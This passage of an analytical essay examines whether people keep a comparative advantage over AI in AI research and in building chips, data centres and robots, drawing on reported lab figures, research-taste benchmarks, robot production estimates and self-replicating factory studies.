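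A shortage of experiments could help human researchers if the same chips can run either experiments or AI researchers. Every instance-hour of AI work then uses compute that could have gone to experiments, and a person who takes over half an instance-hour of that work frees that compute. AI work does compete for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report of July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. But as AI researchers become more efficient, each human hour frees less compute for experiments, so the shortage slows research without giving people much of a role in it.

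### Krier on lasting bottlenecks

In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krier argues that these limits are "structural, not incidental" and that people who expect an explosion dismiss them too easily. He expects AI to keep shortening the time it takes to develop better models. But when 95% of a process is automated, its speed can be limited by the remaining 5%, which may be taste, creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that takes human time. He adds that executives of large organisations notice such limits more than researchers, who see only their own part of the work.

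Krier suspects that current systems are better at exploiting an existing approach than at inventing a new one, especially where they get quick and clear feedback. He expects that, for some time, breakthroughs will come from researchers working with increasingly capable agents on problems that neither could solve alone. Cost is also a limit, because leading models take enormous capital that companies eventually have to earn back by getting customers to use them. Getting customers to do so involves courts, regulators and old computer systems.

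Krier concedes that AI might avoid some bottlenecks by doing things differently. Indian drug companies did this in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes instead of copying Western ones. But those processes took years of trial and adaptation, and he expects the same of AI.

The 5% in his example would still allow research to become up to 20 times as fast under the speed formula, so a year's progress could take less than three weeks. Chan and colleagues would count that as an intelligence explosion, which they define as compressing years of progress into months or less. The 5% is also likely to shrink, because automating it becomes more profitable as everything else speeds up. Krier's argument is stronger for taste, if only a few people have it and hiring more staff can't supply it. But Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is sometimes better than experts at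 predicting which research ideas will work.

Krier's point about customers applies more to the wider economy than to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could quickly become better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Research could then accelerate while the economy hardly changed, for as long as investors kept funding it. Krier mainly doubts that the wider economy will take off explosively within the decade, and he accepts that models may improve quickly in the meantime.

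Bureaucracy differs from taste as a limit on research because a company can remove it without an AI learning anything new. Waiting for a manager to approve each large experiment can delay research as much as a task that only people can do, but the company can drop the approval or let an AI give it.

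## How much human labour AI research uses now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI agents do, and the share done by people fell quickly in 2026. These figures are weaker evidence about comparative advantage, because most of them show whether people or AI did the work, but not what it would have cost for the other to do it.

### What a test would need

A test of comparative advantage needs at least four numbers, which are the costs for a person and for an AI to do each of two tasks to the same standard. Under the hiring rule, a finished task costs w/H for a person and p/A for an AI, plus the cost of checking and of failed attempts. Suppose a person costs $360 to write a piece of code and $120 to choose the next experiment, while an AI costs $36 and $60. The AI is ten times cheaper at writing the code but only twice as cheap at choosing the experiment,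 so people have a comparative advantage in choosing experiments. The company still has no reason to employ people for either task if it can buy more compute at the same price.

The test also has to separate two reasons why a person might still do a task. The AI may be able to do it, but only with compute that is worth more elsewhere. Or the AI may be unable to do it well enough at any price, which makes the task a bottleneck. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a record of who did what, but they can by giving the AI a larger budget. If its results then match a person's, the obstacle was cost.

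### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, they ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to a second account, published in November and summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

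These ratios don't mean that agents do three or six times as much research as people, because an agent that spends eight hours on a wrong idea adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem.

Spending is more informative because it can be compared with pay. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test that compares AI models with human researchers, puts the cost of an expert's time at $119 an hour, or $952 for an eight-hour day. The highest figure in the table comes from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

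| OpenAI researcher | Agent use per day | Multiple of $952 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, August | over $600 | 0.6 |
| 90th percentile, August | over $7,000 | 7.4 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | 2.5 |
| Heaviest users, November | up to $23,000 | 24 |

OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than $119 an hour. At three times that rate, the October median would be slightly less than a day's pay. The spending figures also use the list prices that outside customers pay. Running the agents costs OpenAI less, but if customers would have bought the same capacity, OpenAI gives up roughly the list price by using it internally.

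A company may spend this much on agents because they replace researchers or because they make researchers more productive. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. This implies that a team of ten would be about as well off with six people and the agents as with all ten and no agents. If output rises in proportion to the number of people, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the trade is hypothetical, and it concerns the value of all the agents together, while a hiring decision depends on what one more person would add to a team that already has them.

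An episode in August gives better evidence that OpenAI's compute has an opportunity cost. After early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company confined work on it to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable and flexible when new controls block one use of it. If a person's work freed an hour of compute, the company would therefore quickly put it to another use, as the argument from comparative advantage requires. The episode doesn't show whether that use would be worth more than the person's pay.

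### Which research tasks agents finish

Among delegated tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, agents at OpenAI finished an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to The Rundown AI, the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the increase may be due to researchers learning what to delegate.

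A success rate below one half can still justify handing a task to an agent. Let q be the chance of success, T the hours a person would need, v the hours it takes to check the result and c the cost of the agent's compute. If the person has to do the whole task after a failure, delegation pays when

c + wv < qwT.

The next table applies this to a three-hour task and a six-hour task at $119 an hour, assuming that checking a task takes a sixth as long as doing it.

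| Task | Expected saving, March | Expected saving, October | Cost of checking | Left for compute, March | Left for compute, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $82 | $164 | $60 | $23 | $105 |
| 6 hours | $93 | $250 | $119 | nothing | $131 |

On these assumptions, a company had no reason in March to delegate the longer task, even if compute were free. By October, it could spend more on the longer task than on the shorter one, despite the lower success rate. This may help explain why agent spending rose so fast, although nobody has published the checking times needed to confirm this.

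People also steer agents while the agents work. In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher.

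Agents' success varies a great deal by type of work, which is what comparative advantage depends on. Udinmwen reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If every attempt cost the same and each retry had the same chance of success, an agent would need an average of 1.3 attempts for a successful check and four for a piece of inference code. Relative to the costs of people who do both reliably, an agent's cost per success would be about three times as high for the coding as for the checks. People's comparative advantage would therefore be in difficult systems code, one of the most technical parts of the job. Agents may need more attempts than this, because an agent that fails once for lack of skill is likely to fail again.

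OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research: deciding what to work on, design, coding, running experiments, analysis and communication. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they did more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

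The lack of planning in the agents' output doesn't prove that they plan badly, since a plan takes few words and researchers may enjoy planning or want to stay in charge of it. Researchers' criticisms in OpenAI's interviews are more direct evidence of a weakness. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". But the same interviews suggest that the weakness is shrinking. The interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that the human edge in ideas would last.

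### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's role across all of its AI research and development. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026. The figure had been below 1% in February.

The index uses a scale that Epoch AI proposed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). The Chinese technology news outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At AL4, the level that counts as leading, the AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, but more than 90% had reached at least the level at which AI collaborates. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree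 of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

Having Claude do most of the rating is a serious weakness. Claude may overlook the same flaws in an agent's work that the agent overlooked, and written records may leave out fixes that engineers made. The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the AL4 threshold is set. If much of the work was just below it in February, a modest improvement would have moved a lot of that work to AL4 at once. The index weights tasks by the human time they take, which makes it a fair measure of who does the work, but it includes no prices, so the cost of an agent's time doesn't affect it.

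METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's small team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as without AI. By the speed formula, research would have become only 1.35 times as fast if Claude had done the 26% of work it leads in no time and changed nothing else. If both estimates are roughly right, much of the gain comes from tasks on which people and Claude still work together.

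Neither estimate is firm. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Experts and AI on the same problems

TasteVal is the closest to a real test, because people and AI models attempt the same tasks under the same limits and Jaffe and Sherburn report what each attempt cost. The eight tasks include choosing data to train a language model and making a model resist adversarial prompts. A researcher, either a human expert or an AI model, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind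 and the University of Oxford. The best human attempt at each task serves as the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn score each model by a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs to reach a score / chip-hours the AI needs to reach it.

This compares both sides at the same score, so it meets the condition of equal quality. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

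The cost difference is much larger than the difference in skill. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123. At $119 an hour, the expert's attempt took at most 77 hours. To match the AI's total cost, people would have to work for less than $4 an hour, even if the chip and the coding agent were free. This is a rough measure of the wage ceiling for one kind of research work, about a thirtieth of the experts' hourly rate.

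The experts could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments, so TasteVal doesn't show how much an expert would add to Opus 5.5, which is what an employer would pay for. An expert might add a lot, because people and models worked differently. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The multipliers for individual tasks also often differ by orders of magnitude, which suggests that people have a strong comparative advantage in some kinds of experiment. Readers can't tell which kinds, because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to stop developers from training on them.

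Whether people or an AI agent offer better value can also depend on the budget for a single task. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The first estimates come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggest that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work and costs very roughly $2,500. In six long runs by AI agents, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000.

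At the upper end, the agent and a person would each achieve about a 1.2% improvement for $3,000. After that, the agent's progress levels off while the person's continues. Running the agent again wouldn't add another 1.2%, because the second run tends to find the same easy improvements. An efficient company would therefore start with the agent and switch to people once they make more progress per dollar.

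The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise when their final programs were run again, but those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were real. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a more careful set-up would have cost less, but the agents would probably not have got any further. A bigger budget didn't help them much, which suggests that people still made the later improvements because the agents could not find them.

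The speedrun results for Opus 4.8 are consistent with its TasteVal score of 0.84, which is slightly below the experts' score. Opus 5.5 did far better, so the NanoGPT figures probably understate what the best agents could do at the end of 2026.

### Why tests of research judgement disagree

Researchers use the word "taste" for judgement about which problems and experiments are worth the effort. The best model beats experts on one test of taste, TasteVal, but models do worse than people on another, *TASTE*. For that test, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing.

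The models differ, but the tests also measure different abilities. On TasteVal the problem is fixed and the model learns from each experiment whether its idea worked, so it can do well despite many wrong guesses if it corrects them quickly. On TASTE it has to choose between problems before anyone has run an experiment. TasteVal also judges models against measured results, while Baig and colleagues use experts' opinions, which may be wrong. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could move a model's score by about ten percentage points.

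Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback matters. In four tasks they hid the scoring method, so the model had to work out what counted as progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had seen the scores. Still, one would expect a drop if AI is strongest where results are quick and clear. Most decisions about a large training run lack such feedback.

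Research judgement also includes coming up with new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 solutions into four classes, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a component that the literature does not contain. None counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either; 20% of their solutions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention to produce better results, so the test can't show whether people or AI systems are better at inventing.

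It is still an open question whether AI can do without human ideas in the long run. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could give a model this ability. Anthropic also notes that new paradigms, such as the transformer design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. If so, people could keep doing the rarest and most valuable part of research while the rest took very little of their time.

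### Human checking and human data

Checking AI output has become a large part of the work left to people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. AI sessions that spend most of their time waiting for people are another sign of this constraint.

Anthropic already leaves most of the checking of its agents' behaviour to machines. In August 2026 an automatic monitor examined more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. IT之家 reports that about 50 of these go to a person. Human labour can stay this small as long as the AI picks the right transcripts.

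People also produce data for AI research by writing tasks for models to practise on, rating answers and setting the human standards against which companies measure progress. Each of TasteVal's eight tasks, for example, took its designers about 30 hours. At $9,123 each, 24 expert attempts would cost about $219,000, while six attempts by Opus 5.5 at each of the seven tasks it did not refuse cost about $12,000.

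AI does much of this work too. In TasteVal, one model checked every attempt for cheating, and people confirmed only the cases it flagged. Another model did the literature searches needed to judge whether an idea was new. The remaining work needed people because their own performance or opinions were the product, as with experts whose role was to show how well experts do.

TASTE depends on people in the same way, since its answers are researchers' preferences. The researchers agreed very little at first, so Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. This kind of human labour can remain in demand even when AI is better at research, because the buyer wants to know what people think. But the demand may be small, since a laboratory needs a human standard only once for each test and has less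 use for one when models have far surpassed it.

### Low cost or inability

At the end of 2026, people in AI research mainly chose the problems, judged ambiguous results, wrote the hardest systems code, reviewed what agents produced and decided what to train or release. For most of this work, low cost probably isn't why people still did it. Where AI can match an expert, as on TasteVal, it costs about a thirtieth as much, and a company would have to value compute at many times its market price for the expert to be cheaper. Researchers at OpenAI also delegate more as agents improve, even though the agents' compute could earn money elsewhere.

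Agents seem unable to write the hard systems code. They fail at most of it, though they succeed at most checks on training runs, and a laboratory that pays up to $23,000 a day for one researcher's agents could afford many retries if retrying worked. The NanoGPT agents also stopped finding improvements before their budget ran out.

The evidence on judgement is mixed, because more compute does help. Fable 5's agreement with experts on TASTE rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest effort. On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, which cost 53% more and raised its compute efficiency by an estimated 38%, though the range includes no gain. So price explains part of the gap in judgement. But a laboratory could spend thirty times as much on Opus 5.5 without paying more than it would for an expert, so price alone would not keep people in this role for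 long.

A company may reserve decisions about training and release for people even if an AI could make them better. None of the published figures separate decisions that AI cannot make from decisions that people have chosen to keep.

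## Human labour in chips, data centres and robots

AI research takes place mostly on computers, so an AI that outperforms researchers can take over their work as soon as it has enough compute. Making chips and data centres requires mining metals, installing machines and connecting cables, which an AI can't do without robots. People may therefore remain useful in physical work after AI replaces them in research. Chip design lies between the two, since it is intellectual work whose results depend on factories.

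### AI in chip design

Google has used AI to lay out several generations of its AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) describes a system that arranges the blocks of a chip in hours, a job that takes people weeks or months. By 2026 Google also regularly used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, to improve the design of its next TPUs. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent proposed a circuit that was counterintuitive but so efficient that it became part of the chip. In two days it also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. These are narrow problems in which a computer can score each attempt, so they suit AI better than deciding what kind of chip to build.

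OpenAI used its models to help design Jalapeño, a chip for running finished AI models. OpenAI reports that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the completed design to the factory. In its original announcement, OpenAI credits the speed to its own engineers and the chip company Broadcom as well as to AI, so we can't tell from the nine months how much labour the AI replaced. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip, instead count from the first hiring and get about 16 months to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast.

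Other chip companies can buy similar help. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, all offer AI agents. However, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that the companies define autonomy differently and that older tools still check the agents' work. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys planned to make its seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026.

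Faster design shortens only part of the time needed to deliver a new chip. If a chip takes nine months to design and another six to manufacture, test and install, then by the speed formula even instant design would deliver it only 2.5 times as fast. To do better, the company would have to speed up the factories and building sites.

### From the mine to the data centre

The physical work begins with mining, where people drive trucks, operate drills and maintain the equipment that turns ore into metal. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, analyses American production data in which mining is only about 1% of output. If employing people made mined materials three times as expensive, total costs would rise by only about 2%. Companies therefore have little reason to hurry to automate mines unless a shortage of miners limits the supply of materials such as copper, which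 they need to build data centres.

In chip factories, machines already do most of the processing and carry silicon wafers from one step to the next. People install and repair these machines and trace the causes of defects. AI could take over the intellectual part of this work, such as working out from sensor readings why a batch failed, but replacing a worn pump would still take a technician or a capable robot.

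AI's demand for human labour is most visible in construction. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that construction work related to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The estimate compares growth since 2022 with the broader trend in construction, so it doesn't count everyone who builds data centres. In June 2026 it was 212,000. In November, total American employment fell by 6,000, but specialist contractors for non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500.

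If each of the 319,000 jobs costs $100,000 a year, together they cost about $32 billion a year. By comparison, Lichtenberg reports that yearly American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level. Companies could therefore raise builders' pay substantially without adding much to the total cost of AI.

A company building a data centre may have good reason to pay electricians well, because an unfinished building delays the use of expensive chips. Suppose the data centre will run 10,000 copies of an AI and an instance-hour costs $10. Opening a day earlier gains 240,000 instance-hours, worth $2.4 million. If 100 electricians can bring the opening forward by a day by each working eight extra hours, the company can pay up to $3,000 for each of those hours. More compute elsewhere cannot connect the cables, so the electricians are a bottleneck. Their advantage shrinks if compute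 gets cheaper. At $1 per instance-hour, the company can pay at most $300 per extra hour.

Most of these jobs end when the building is finished. A smaller staff then replaces failed chips, cables and cooling equipment. Data centres also need power stations and transmission lines, which other crews build and repair. Repairs are hard for robots when each fault is in a different place and the parts are difficult to reach. But a company could design its data centres so that a simple robot can replace whole units. People would then have less repair work even if robots never learned to make repairs the way people do.

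### People working under AI direction

A company can copy an AI onto another suitable computer in minutes, but a factory has to build each robot from motors, gears and sensors. Human bodies already exist, and people raise children for reasons unrelated to AI companies, so an employer has to pay an electrician's wage but not the cost of raising the electrician. If AI becomes better than people at all intellectual work while robots are still scarce, people's comparative advantage will probably be in physical work.

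Hadshar and Davidson's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages, starting with one in which AI directs human workers. The AI can redesign a factory, teach people new trades and guide them through each job, for example by watching through a camera and giving spoken instructions. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. A gain that large would also require better machines and more materials.

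Cheaper compute can make these workers more valuable. Suppose an experienced electrician's work is worth $60 an hour and a beginner's is worth $20. With continuous guidance from an AI, the beginner's work is worth $40. If the AI costs $10 an hour, $30 is left after paying for compute, so the beginner can earn more than before. If it costs $50 an hour, the guidance costs more than the $20 it adds. Cheaper compute lowers the wage ceiling for human testers when it competes with them, but it can raise the ceiling for beginners by making them more skilful. The guidance may also lower experienced electricians' pay, because more people can do the job.

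When an AI directs the work, it also takes over much of the human judgement, deciding what to do next while the person supplies hands, eyes and movement. People would still be doing physical work in AI's own production, but they might not understand what they were building or have any say in it.

### What robots cost and what they can do

A worker's wage ceiling in physical work depends on the cost of a robot as well as the compute that controls it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing one $30-an-hour worker on each shift. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and compute. The next table adds compute and also considers a robot that works at half a person's speed.

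| Compute per robot-hour | Payback at human speed | Payback at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| $10 | 9 weeks | 36 weeks |
| $20 | 18 weeks | never |

Cheap robots could therefore still leave work for people if controlling the robots took a lot of expensive compute. But a robot may need much less compute than one running copy of a leading AI, especially for repetitive jobs.

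The prices in the example are plausible. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Binder expects humanoids to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make them in the same numbers as cars, because humanoids and cars use similar parts.

Today's robots are much less useful than the example assumes. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds that most humanoids can't do much productive work and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. The report, written for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025.

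| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoid robots started from such a small number that it is a poor guide to the future. The market for robotic arms has grown slowly, and it is a better example of what happens after robots become useful for a limited set of jobs.

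Binder argues that control, not hardware, holds robots back. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple split-hook prostheses. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble boxes with ordinary cameras and grippers. These examples show that many jobs don't need a humanlike hand, but they don't show that a robot can do those jobs as quickly and reliably as a person. Remote-controlled machines have mostly been used where people couldn't go, so their record is little evidence of whether they could compete on an ordinary building site.

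Better hands could also slow production. Humanoids need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output of two types of reducer could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. If many manufacturers adopt complex hands like those of Tesla's Optimus, with roughly 50 actuators each, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. However, software may reduce the need for such hands, and reducers are much easier to make than chips.

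Denain and Rivière think that if robots became useful enough to cause a huge rise in demand at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Their estimates assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't yet help much to build more robots.

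A robot that works around the clock puts in 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At human speed, ten million new robots a year could do the work of 42 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so robots would take a long time to replace them all. AI's own production employs far fewer people, and about 76,000 such robots would match the working hours behind Goldman's 319,000 jobs. AI companies could also outbid other buyers for the first capable machines. The time it takes to build robots therefore protects people who build data centres much less than it protects physical workers in general. The jobs of data centre builders depend mostly on how soon robots can do the work at all.

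Making robots takes little factory labour. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants producing 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 8 to 24 hours of human work per robot, which a capable robot could do within a day or two. At $30 an hour, this labour would cost $240 to $720, or at most 2.4% of the price of a $30,000 robot. These figures exclude the labour in components and materials.

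### How fast robots could multiply

In the second stage of *The Industrial Explosion*, robots replace people in physical work and build more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. At that rate, robots that began by doing 1% as much physical work as people would match people in less than seven years. In the third stage, atomically precise manufacturing builds things from individual atoms and molecules, and tiny machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same stages, including the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources.

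The later estimates depend heavily on experience curves, the tendency of costs to fall by a similar percentage each time total past production doubles. If robots need fewer resources to copy themselves as production grows, each doubling can take less time than the one before. An AI that learned ten times as much from each robot could reach the same efficiency after making a tenth as many robots. But the curves are based on products that people improved within a limited range, so extending them to machines that copy themselves every week is much more speculative than extending them over a few more doublings.

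Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage without assuming any new technology. He uses American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the buildings and equipment each industry has. He adds robots and chips to replace the workers, then uses John von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which this economy could grow by reinvesting its output. He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

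Today's economy can't grow that fast because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. The economy also consumes about four-fifths of its output, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could build its own workforce along with its factories. In Binder's model, it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half of its output. Robots and chips account for such a small part of production that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely change the doubling time.

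These rates are for an economy that no longer needs human workers. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and builders at the start of the boom. Human labour could then be in great demand, and more people might work in factories, while companies build the machines that would later make human labour unnecessary. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

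One objection is that some physical tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers. This assumes that former office workers, farmers and drivers could all learn the remaining tasks. If those tasks took years to learn, or few people could do them, growth would slow much sooner. On Binder's account, every factory would also still employ people until machines could do the last task.

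Shortages of materials and components could also slow growth. The tables cover broad industries, so a shortage of one part, such as a precision reducer, wouldn't show up in them. Binder thinks mineral costs would matter little, but expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. If the economy ran on solar, batteries and nuclear power at present costs instead of fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years than one to double. Regulation and slow adoption could delay growth further, though Binder doubts that every country would refuse the profits for long.

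### Closure and the last few parts

A robot factory can copy itself without outside help only if it can obtain or make everything it contains. Von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape, picks up the parts it needs and joins them into another machine. It then gives the new machine a copy of the tape and switches the new machine on. The design showed how self-reproduction could work in principle, but it assumed a supply of complicated parts that the machine did not have to make.

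In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group planned a 100-ton factory on the Moon that would grow by using lunar soil, and considered where its parts would come from (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). The group used the term *closure* for the degree to which a factory can meet its own needs. Full closure covers matter, energy and information, so a factory that people control from Earth lacks full closure of information even if it makes every part.

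Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves had estimated that they could reach 90–96% closure of matter. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA group then calculated how much lunar soil a factory would need to process to get all the chemical elements it required.

| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of product, full closure |
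|---|---|---|
| Planned lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| American use of non-fuel resources, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three mixes pass 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. With the mix of American industry, obtaining the last few per cent takes more than 200 times as much soil. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that importing the last 5–10% may be cheaper.

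Suppose a 100-ton factory makes 96 tons of the parts for each copy and imports the other four. Making those parts too would take a special plant that costs F = $1 billion and can supply all the factories. If M is the mass of imports per copy, i their price per kilogram and m the cost per kilogram of making them, the plant is worth building when the number of copies exceeds

F / (M(i − m)).

With M at 4,000 kilograms and m at $100, the result depends on the price of the imports.

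| Import price per kilogram | Saving per copy from making the parts | Copies needed to repay the plant |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.4 million | 2,500 |
| $1,000 | $3.6 million | 278 |
| $10,000 | $39.6 million | 26 |

If imports cost $100 or less, making the parts never pays. At $1,000, a company that planned 100 copies should import the parts, while one that planned 1,000 should build the plant. If one factory and all its copies each made one copy a year, the 278th copy would arrive in the ninth year.

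Imports can also limit growth. If suppliers can provide only 400 tons a year, the company can build at most 100 copies a year. The number of factories doubles each year until it reaches 128, after which the company can add only 100 a year. The company then has a reason to make the parts itself, even when importing them is cheaper per copy.

Human labour can play the same role as the imported parts. A factory may do 96% of its work with machines and hire people for the rest until the factory is large enough to recoup the cost of automating that too. But a factory that makes 96% of its own parts by weight may still rely on people for much more than 4% of its labour. Chips, for example, weigh very little but need some of the most complicated factories and supply chains in the world.

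In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that the company expected the plant to produce $70 million of output in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million five years later with 200. An ordinary machine factory with the same output would have needed more than ten times as many people. Under this plan, output per person would roughly double, but the number of staff would also double because total output would grow more than fourfold.

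Freitas and Gilbreath expected fully self-reproducing factories to be possible on Earth eventually, but left open whether they would be economical. They thought people would keep some jobs for a long time, either because the tasks would be hard to automate or because people might want to do them. A company on Earth has less to gain from automating the last few jobs than one on the Moon, because it can hire people who already live near the factory, while lunar workers must be flown in and supplied with air and food.

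## Whether a machine with its own goals would trade with people

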